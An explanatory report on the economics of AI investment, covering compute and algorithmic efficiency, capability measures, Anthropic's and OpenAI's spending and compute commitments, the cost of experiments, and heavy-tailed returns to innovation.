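# AI investment, concentrated returns, and whether spending drives capability gains

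## What does it mean to say that AI spending brings returns?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centres and research, and over the same years their models have become far more capable. The economics of AI investment is largely about whether the spending causes the improvement, and whether better models could then bring in enough revenue, or do enough of the research themselves, for progress to accelerate. In these discussions, "return" can refer to several different quantities, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

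### Compute, efficiency and capability

Much of the money pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers process a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the parameters until the model predicts the text well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a standard rule that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

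Inference means running a finished model, whether for a customer or for the developer's own staff. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists customer prices for the model GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs the customer about a third of a cent.

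Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In their example, algorithmic progress had by 2026 cut the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, so efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year. In the simplest models of AI progress, compute and efficiency multiply to give "effective compute", so doubling either one has the same effect. That holds only if an improvement saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs, and some improvements may not.

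Capability is harder to measure. Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored from 0 to 100 per cent, but the best models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by fitting one statistical model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The fit assigns a capability number to each AI model and a difficulty number to each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve based on the gap between the two numbers, and is 50 per cent when they are equal. This places AI models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

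Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a testing organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A 10-point lead therefore meant tasks about four times as long. A single number hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

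An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the elasticity of AI research output to computing equipment at about 0.20, so 10 per cent more equipment would yield about 2 per cent more output. They inferred this figure from income shares rather than by observing how output changed with equipment. Employees of US research and development organisations receive about 80 per cent of the value those organisations add, and Douglas and Verstyuk assigned the remaining 20 per cent to capital. Under standard theory, that share can be used as the elasticity if managers choose the best mix of people and machines and both earn competitive rates. The result fits the slow growth of AI papers and patents, which doubled about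 every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. It fits benchmark performance less well, since their benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years.

### Financial, capability and research returns

A financial return is profit on money invested. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That is about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar of compute, up from 50 cents a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $693 million, although it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Compute spending covers both serving current customers and training models that may earn money later, so the ratio doesn't measure the return on any particular model.

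The capability return is the improvement in models per dollar. It depends on how many FLOP a dollar buys and how much capability each FLOP adds, which can change independently. Over the decades that Douglas and Verstyuk studied, the stock of computing power in the United States grew almost entirely because computation became cheaper, with spending contributing much less. Cunningham and colleagues draw on Epoch AI's work for an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If that relation holds and the price of computation stays constant, each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the one before. For example, going from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one adds as many points as going from $100 million to $1 billion.

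Some gains in capability need no new training. OpenAI reports that better software around its model GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model itself. The software kept earlier reasoning available and managed the model's working text.

A research return is the amount of discovery per unit of effort. For periods of steady progress, Cunningham and colleagues measure it as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that help with research. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1. If effort has to grow ninefold a year for efficiency to triple, the return is 0.5, because the growth rates are logarithms and ln 3 is half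 of ln 9. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady technical progress has required ever more research effort.

A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose its researchers find a method that halves the cost of training, and every competitor copies it within months. The research return is excellent and every company gets better models per dollar, but competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers. Similarly, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 per cent in July 2026, which gave customers five times as many tokens per dollar, but whether OpenAI gained financially depends on how much more they bought.

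### Concentration among ideas and among companies

"Concentrated returns" can mean that a few technical advances produce most of the improvement, or that a few companies earn most of the money. These two claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

Calculating how much each advance contributed takes some care because efficiency gains multiply. Suppose efficiency rises a hundredfold, with one idea contributing a factor of 50 and twenty smaller ideas together contributing a factor of 2. To get shares that add up to 100 per cent, analysts have to use logarithms, and by that measure the one idea accounts for about 85 per cent of the gain. To find such a pattern in practice, researchers have to test the parts of each method separately.

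The evidence of companies' returns is in their accounts, which are hard to separate because the companies do business with one another. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to the Hindustan Times. Some of Anthropic's spending is therefore revenue for its investors. Any claim about how much "AI companies" earn needs to make clear whether it covers the firms that build models, the firms that rent out data centres, or both.

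Neither kind of concentration implies the other. Mertens and colleagues estimate that technical progress shared across the industry made a unit of training compute 7.5 times as effective in late 2024 and early 2025 as it had been about two years before. Even if a single idea accounted for all of that progress, it would have given no company a lead over rivals that also used it. Conversely, a company with ordinary methods could earn most of the industry's profits because it had more chips or customers.

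### From money to capability and back

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, describes the company's growth as a "flywheel". Investment in compute supports research and produces more capable models, those models make better products, more people pay for the products, and the revenue funds the next round of compute. Written out as a chain, the claim runs:

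money → inputs → advances → capability → revenue → more money

AI spending pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers. Developers can use compute for larger training runs, which raise capability directly, or for experiments that test new methods, some of which lead to advances. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models both uses. In the model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which grows at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find.

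Revenue is less tightly linked to further funding than Friar's description suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on how much investors expect the companies to earn. OpenAI lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funds. The cycle can therefore continue for years without profits, and it can stall even while products are selling well if investors lower their expectations.

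More capable models can also help with AI research directly, without first bringing in revenue. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped its engineers optimise the software that serves its models, cutting serving costs by 20 per cent. The saving frees chips and money, but it does not improve how the next model is trained. Anthropic describes a broader use in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). It warns that its "increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development" may push capabilities ahead of its safety work.

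Each arrow in these loops corresponds to an elasticity, and in Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. A single weak link therefore makes the whole loop weak, even if the others are strong. This is a reason to test the links separately, and it also matters for whether AI progress could keep accelerating without further growth in staff or compute.

### Why rising together is not enough

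Friar supports the flywheel claim with figures. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. She concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth.

She may be right, but the figures do not establish it. They are two series of three points, each roughly tripling every year, and any two quantities that triple every year will track each other this closely, even if they are unrelated. Much else was also rising between 2023 and 2025. For instance, researchers found better methods, which could have raised revenue even with a fixed stock of chips.

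By OpenAI's own account, good results also lead to more spending. Friar writes that the company commits capital "against real demand signals", and in July it listed user growth, revenue and progress in model capability among the evidence behind its investment decisions. Part of the match between spending and results is close to automatic, since a company with ten times the customers needs many more machines to serve them.

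The same difficulty arises when returns are measured in capability instead of revenue. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models from 2018 to 2025 and found two nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with almost the same slope. They conclude that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well. But the causal part of this conclusion comes from their model, especially its assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. They call this assumption contestable, and in an appendix they add human researchers as a second input. If staff and compute have grown at similar rates, both versions of the model fit the past equally well, but they give different forecasts if compute growth slows and hiring does not.

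Comparisons are more informative when they hold other factors fixed. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but were trained with nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, and one common slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation within the families. The rise slowed somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and they do not treat the result as decisive because it covers only two families. It also concerns only training compute, so it does not show whether more experiments produce more advances. Mertens and colleagues use a wider sample of 809 models and adjust for release period and developer, which removes much of the shared trend. Hidden differences can remain after this adjustment, since a developer might, for example, give its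 best data to the model with the largest budget.

For research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which companies would give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what the teams produce. They concede this would be expensive. The cheapest substitute they offer is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though this would yield informed opinions rather than measurements.

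## What do AI companies spend the money on?

Most of the money goes on data centres and the chips inside them. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend the largest sums, which they record as capital expenditure (capex), meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their machines, so their spending appears as a running cost and as contracts to pay in later years.

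### Capital expenditure at the four largest companies

The Financial Times put the four companies' combined capex for 2025 at $410 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2025. That brought the total for the first nine months to over $515 billion. The companies raised their plans for the full year as it went on:

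| Company | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

A bigger budget doesn't always buy more computing power. Meta raised its spending plan in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Budgets can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

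Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses, and all four companies buy servers for older businesses such as web hosting, search or advertising. The total is therefore an upper limit on what these four companies invest in AI, but the industry as a whole could invest more, because other companies also build data centres and buy chips.

Adding developers' compute bills to the capex total would count many machines twice. Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $10 billion and rents them to a developer for $3 billion a year over five years. The cloud company reports $10 billion of capex at the start, and the developer reports $15 billion of costs over the five years for the same servers. Capex shows how much capacity the industry is building, while a developer's costs show what it uses the capacity for.

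### How Anthropic divides its compute bill

Anthropic's costs are unusually well documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company that does this in the United States must first file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October and last amended it on 17 November, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

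Anthropic spent roughly $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It spent more in the third quarter than in the first two combined, which totaled $8.95 billion. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares this growth with a threefold annual increase at OpenAI.

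Anthropic reports the cost of running Claude for paying customers separately, under "cost of revenue". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used that figure to estimate how the bill for the first half of the year divides:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
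| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it, which are maximums, so it is a minimum. For example, if cost of revenue includes anything besides compute, serving customers took less compute than the table shows and research took more. On these figures, training, research and internal use made up at least 66 per cent of compute spending in 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. They also account for about 71 per cent of the increase in total compute spending between the two periods.

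These are accounting categories, not separate sets of machines. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also says that customers want more than it can supply, so a chip running an experiment could have been earning revenue instead. Those lost sales are a cost of research that the compute bill does not include.

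"Internal use" makes the research figure harder to interpret, because an Anthropic engineer who asks Claude to write code is using inference for research. Such use may be substantial, since Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

The published totals also put a rough upper limit on Anthropic's pay for staff outside sales and marketing. Its revenue and operating loss for the first half of 2026 imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Compute cost $8.95 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.2 billion, most of it fees to companies that resell Claude, according to the Hindustan Times. That leaves $4.8 billion to $5.5 billion for everything else, including the pay of researchers, engineers and administrators. The range allows for the chance that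 some of the $3.2 billion was compute for free users, which the compute figure already includes. Even if everything left over was pay, Anthropic spent more on compute for training, research and internal use than on all its staff outside sales and marketing.

In the research organisations that Douglas and Verstyuk studied, by contrast, most of the value added went to employees, so they estimated an elasticity of only about 0.20 for computing equipment. The same reasoning would put Anthropic's elasticity for compute above 0.5. This estimate is rough, because the compute figure includes final training runs and the method assumes that managers have already found the best mix of people and machines. Still, an elasticity inferred from ordinary research organisations may be much too low for a company like Anthropic.

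OpenAI's figures are less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts its 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The journalist Ed Zitron reported these numbers from OpenAI's audited statement, and the Financial Times verified them. The payments to Microsoft don't show how much of the compute went to research, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI divides its spending the way Anthropic does.

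### What Anthropic has agreed to pay in future

Anthropic's contracts for future compute are far larger than its current bill. In September and October 2026, press reports put them at anything from about $520 billion to about $810 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* (2026) carried a Reuters total from a confidential draft of the registration statement. A Fortune article by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the first public version, as did Tom's Hardware. Anthropic then supplied its own total in the amendments. Each number counts something different:

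| Total | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, late September | Deals with six suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | Public version, 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of chips that Anthropic expects to receive in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Public version, 26 October | All the deals that Anthropic named, including maximums and estimates |
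| $895.4 billion | Amendment, 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment, 10 November | The same total, updated |

The Reuters figure of "at least $518 billion" consists of $161.2 billion for equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD and up to $84.5 billion for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The total could be lower, because the xAI amount is a maximum and Anthropic could cancel most of that deal with 90 days' notice. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up the 80 per cent of the total that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

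Tom's Hardware's total is $264 billion to $289 billion higher. About $139 billion of the difference comes from contracts that had grown or were missing from the Reuters list. SpaceX's maximum had risen to $120.5 billion and Microsoft's minimum to $44.9 billion. Two companies that rent out chips, Nscale and Lambda, together added about $86 billion. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is for deliveries of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic expects to pay this money, but the amount depends on how much capacity suppliers make available.

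Anthropic's own total is higher than that of Tom's Hardware's list, even though it excludes arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion. Without the expected TPU deliveries and the AMD deal, which also has no fixed amount, Tom's Hardware's list adds up to about $637 billion. Roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from contracts that Anthropic signed later or did not describe. Some of it may come from Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide land, electricity and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports $125.2 billion of payments under five-year leases for that programme.

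About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in spending commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion without such terms.

The payments also stretch over nearly two decades, so comparing the $900.9 billion with one year's capex or revenue would be misleading. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. This averages about $106 billion a year up to the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year afterwards. The increase will still be steep, since Anthropic was spending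 almost $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's capacity alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter.

Anthropic signs contracts so far ahead because new capacity takes years to arrange. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order compute long before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Ordering too little is also expensive. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher unit price than in its long-term contracts. How much compute a dollar buys therefore depends partly on how well a company forecast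 its needs a year or more earlier.

These contracts reserve general capacity that Anthropic can use for research or for customers, so they don't show how much it will invest in better models.

### Experiments and final training runs

AI companies use research compute for final training runs, which produce the parameters of released models, and for experiments. Experiments here include all the work before or around the final runs, even training models that the company never releases.

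Josh You estimated in October 2025 that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and about 10 per cent to final training runs.

To make such an estimate, an outsider needs to know the company's total research compute and the cost of the final runs behind its released models. The second number is especially uncertain when a company doesn't publish how large its models are or how long it trained them. But experiments would still account for most of OpenAI's research compute even if the estimate were far off. Their share would be 80 per cent if final runs cost twice as much as You's estimate implies, and 70 per cent if they cost three times as much. The estimate also covers only one company in one year, and a developer with an unusually large final run would spend a smaller share on experiments. Anthropic's $5.93 billion can't be used to check the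 estimate, because it combines experiments, final runs and staff use of Claude.

Experiments take so much compute because researchers usually can't tell in advance which ideas will work. To test a change to the training method, they can train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare the results. If the change helps, they repeat the test with larger models, since an improvement in a small model may shrink or disappear in a large one. Researchers can rule out most ideas using small models, but testing the few that remain takes much more compute.

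Suppose a team tests 100 ideas at $100,000 each, then the best ten at $2 million each, then the best two at $10 million each, and adopts one. The three rounds cost $10 million, $20 million and $20 million, for a total of $50 million. The tests of the winning idea cost only $12.1 million, so counting them alone would put the cost of the advance at about a quarter of its true level. In the simplest case, where every trial costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c/p*. An advance can therefore become more expensive because trials cost more or because fewer of them succeed.

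The price of a single final training run leaves out even more. If 90 per cent of a company's research compute goes to experiments, its total research compute costs ten times as much as its final runs, before counting salaries. This ratio applies to a company's whole annual budget and shouldn't be used to price an individual model. Some of OpenAI's 2024 experiments may have contributed to models released later, and others to several models at once. Failed experiments can also be useful, because they show researchers which ideas to drop.

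The distinction between final training runs and experiments matters when comparing developers. A company that copies a published method can skip the trials that led to it, so its final run may be cheap even though the method was expensive to discover. Its low training bill would show that the method is efficient, but not that research is cheap. The effect of extra spending can also depend on where it goes. Spending more on a final run makes one model larger or trains it for longer, and developers can partly predict the results from smaller runs. Spending more on experiments buys more attempts, and the return depends on how often they succeed and how much the successes are worth.

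## Why would a few advances bring most of the returns?

Some research projects turn out to be worth far more than others. Economists have measured the value of inventions, patents and start-ups, and a small minority usually account for most of it. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but make up much of the total. By contrast, the tallest tenth of people account for only slightly more than a tenth of everyone's combined height.

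### Evidence from inventions, patents and start-ups

In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the top tenth of each sample they studied earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the sample's total returns. They concluded that a programme to advance technology can succeed even if most of its projects fail, and that it should be judged more by its few big successes than by its failures.

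Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, used share prices to estimate what patents were worth. The US patent office announces new patents on Tuesdays, so they measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market from that Tuesday to Thursday. Amazon's shares, for example, rose 34 per cent in the two days after it received a patent in 2001 on using electronic shopping carts to recommend products. They estimated how much of each movement came from the patent, multiplied that by the company's market value, and scaled the result up because investors had already expected many of the applications to succeed.

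Their sample covers 1.8 million patents from 1926 to 2010. In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million, the average was $10.4 million, and one in a hundred was worth more than $121 million. The percentiles they report imply that the top tenth of patents held at least 37 per cent of the total value and the bottom half at most 9 per cent.

Much of this spread comes from the size of the companies, because a gain of 0.3 per cent is worth far more at a giant company than at a small one. The share-price gain that Kogan and colleagues attribute to the patent was about four times as large at the 99th percentile as at the median, but the dollar value was 38 times as large. The difference in dollar value may be real, because a large company can use an invention in more products, but the effect of company size makes these figures weaker evidence that some ideas are much better than others.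 Kogan and colleagues also acknowledge that their average values look rather high.

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, most of which fail. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined US start-ups that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent lost money for their investors. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the money invested, but those companies produced about half of the gross return. In an extreme case, the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion.

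Many of the start-ups had no recorded final value. Leaving them out could have caused survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted or left good records. Kerr and colleagues instead assumed that companies sold for an undisclosed price had fetched 1.5 times the investment, and that dormant companies had returned a quarter of it. Their results changed little under a wide range of other assumptions.

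Their employment data show how large this error can be. They followed a group of new companies from 1986–1997, all without venture capital, until 2007. By then 66 per cent had shut down, and the rest employed 67 per cent as many people as the whole group had at the start. If the survivors began at average size, they had roughly doubled their staff, even though the group's total employment had fallen by a third. Patent records similarly leave out research that finds nothing, so they can't show what an average research project is worth.

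### Measuring how heavy the tail is

Economists often describe heavy tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of attempts worth more than *x* falls in proportion to *x*⁻ᵃ. A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. When *a* = 2, results ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare, but when *a* = 1.2 they are only about 16 times as rare. For any *a* above 1, the top fraction *p* of attempts holds this share of the total:

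*p*^(1 − 1/*a*)

The formula comes from ranking attempts from best to worst. The attempt at fraction *q* from the top has a value proportional to *q*^(−1/*a*), so the combined value of the top fraction *p* is proportional to *p*^(1 − 1/*a*). This expression equals 1 when *p* is 1, so it gives the top fraction's share of the total value. The top tenth therefore holds about 68 per cent of the total when *a* = 1.2 and 32 per cent when *a* = 2. For the top hundredth, the shares are 46 and 10 per cent.

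If Scherer and Harhoff's samples followed this formula exactly, their range of 48 to 93 per cent would correspond to exponents between about 1.5 and 1.03. But in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, Scherer (1996) found that university patent royalties, drug profits and returns on high-technology start-ups fitted a lognormal distribution better than a Pareto one. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. It can be just as concentrated as a Pareto distribution, but its extreme values eventually become rarer.

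Lognormal values arise when many random percentage changes multiply. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, tested this explanation with simulations, including one based on the monthly share-price changes of high-technology start-ups. In a simpler version, every start-up either doubles or halves in value each year, with equal probability. After ten years the median start-up still has its original value, but the best 5.5 per cent hold 68 per cent of the total value. Every start-up in this example had the same prospects, so concentrated returns don't prove that the winners began with better ideas.

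### How much more attempts improve the best result

Suppose a company tries *n* ideas and can use only the best one. With a Pareto tail, the value of the best idea grows like *n*^(1/*a*), so when *a* = 2, trying a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one ten times as valuable. With an exponential tail, where each equal step up in value cuts the number of ideas above it by the same factor, the value of the best idea grows only like log *n*.

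The table below compares four distributions, taking the "best" to be the value that one attempt in *n* exceeds:

| Distribution | Share held by the top tenth | Improvement in the best from 100 to 10,000 attempts | Improvement from 10,000 to 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, *a* = 1.2 | 68% | 46 times | 46 times |
| Lognormal with the same top-tenth share | 68% | 11 times | 6 times |
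| Pareto, *a* = 2 | 32% | 10 times | 10 times |
| Exponential | 33% | 2 times | 1.5 times |

The top tenth of results holds about a third of the value under both the exponential distribution and the Pareto distribution with *a* = 2, but additional attempts help far more in the Pareto case. So a company can't tell how much it would gain from further search just by knowing how concentrated its past returns were. It would need to know how often the most extreme results occur, and it has few of those to learn from.

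The distribution of idea values can greatly change the right budget. Suppose each attempt costs $50,000 and produces an idea worth $2 million on average, but the company can use only the best one. To maximise its expected profit, the company should stop after about 40 attempts if the values follow an exponential distribution, and after about 310 if they follow a Pareto distribution with *a* = 2.

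Even with a Pareto tail, returns diminish when spending a hundred times as much produces a best idea that is only ten times as good. A venture capital fund is in a better position because it owns shares in all its winners. If it could find twice as many equally promising start-ups, its expected return would double. An AI developer is somewhere in between, since it can combine several improvements in one model, but some of them replace others.

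Funding many attempts also reduces risk less than it would with ordinary risks. With ordinary risks, making a portfolio a hundred times as large makes its average return about ten times as predictable. With a Pareto tail and *a* = 1.2, the average return becomes only about twice as predictable, because a single huge success can still change it. Scherer and Harhoff likewise concluded that even a large portfolio of innovations leaves substantial risk.

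### Why steady progress needs ever more search

In the decades after the Second World War, the United States employed more and more researchers, but the number of patents and the growth rate of productivity stayed roughly constant. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explained this with a search model in which researchers draw new production techniques at random from a distribution and patent a technique only if it beats the best so far. After 1,000 independent draws, the next has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record, and after a million draws, about 1 in a million, whatever the shape of the distribution. Each new patent therefore tends to take more research than the last.

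The shape of the distribution determines how large each improvement is. For a constant number of patents to produce steady growth, each patent must on average raise productivity by the same percentage. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the work, shows that this requires a Pareto distribution. The growth rate of productivity then equals the growth rate of the total number of draws, divided by *a*. With *a* = 2, researchers have to increase that total by 4 per cent a year to raise productivity by 2 per cent a year.

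If research effort stops growing, progress slows. When *a* = 2, a team that makes 1,000 attempts every year doubles its first-year best result by the end of year 4, doubles it again by year 16, and again by year 64.

When Kortum set his model's parameters to fit the growth of research staff and productivity, it predicted more research spending than companies actually do. He could match actual spending by using statistical estimates of how research affects productivity, but research then explained only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth.

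In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Stanford economist Charles Jones showed that growth can be steady without a Pareto tail. He models new ideas as recipes that can each include or leave out any existing ingredient, so 10 ingredients allow 1,024 recipes and 20 allow more than a million. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, so going from 10 to 20 ingredients doubles it. If researchers add ingredients at a constant percentage rate, the best recipe then improves at a constant percentage rate. With a Pareto tail, the same increase in recipes would make growth keep accelerating.

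The two models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's, a constant flow of large improvements is enough for steady growth, while in Jones's each improvement is small, so steady growth requires a rising number of them. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but by 2019 the number had reached 186,000. Changes in patent law may explain some of the rise, so Jones also looked at the years from 1950 to 1990, before most of the surge. Patenting declined in only 8 of 129 technology classes. He concludes that the evidence favours thin tails, but acknowledges that economists have no solid measure of innovation.

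Profits can be heavy-tailed even when technical quality is thin-tailed, because a slightly better product can win a whole market and luck can multiply a small early lead. Jones points out that his model can't by itself explain the large and lasting differences in productivity and profit margins between companies, so those differences must have some other source. Patent values and start-up returns are therefore a poor guide to how much better the next technical idea will be.

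In both models, steady progress requires growing research effort, which is one possible explanation for the finding that ideas get harder to find. In Jones's model, researchers also face an enormous number of combinations. He recalls the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", and suggests that researchers can reject most of them at a glance.

### When concentrated returns justify more spending

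More attempts help most when they are independent. Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments that are variations on 100 ideas, and variations on the same idea succeed or fail together. Its best result will be about as good as the best of 100 independent attempts. With a Pareto tail and *a* = 2, that is a tenth as good as the best of 10,000. Rival companies can waste money in the same way if they work in secret on the same idea. Jones's main results assume independent draws, though he expects them to hold if the correlation between related recipes fades quickly.

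Spending also goes further when researchers can recognise winners early, because less of it goes to projects that fail. Investors seem to find this very hard. Kerr and colleagues obtained the records of a successful venture capital firm that had invested more than $1 billion. Its partners had scored each start-up when they first invested, but the correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. The start-ups that did extremely well had received much the same scores as the ones that failed. The partners had chosen to fund all of these start-ups, so they may have been better at rejecting bad proposals than at ranking good ones.

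Cheap tests can reduce that cost. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a $110 project that has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. It loses $10 on average, so it isn't worth funding. Suppose a test gives a good result one time in ten, and a project that passes has a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected profit after a good result is $890, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $89. The test helps because the investor can abandon the project after a bad result, before paying the full price.

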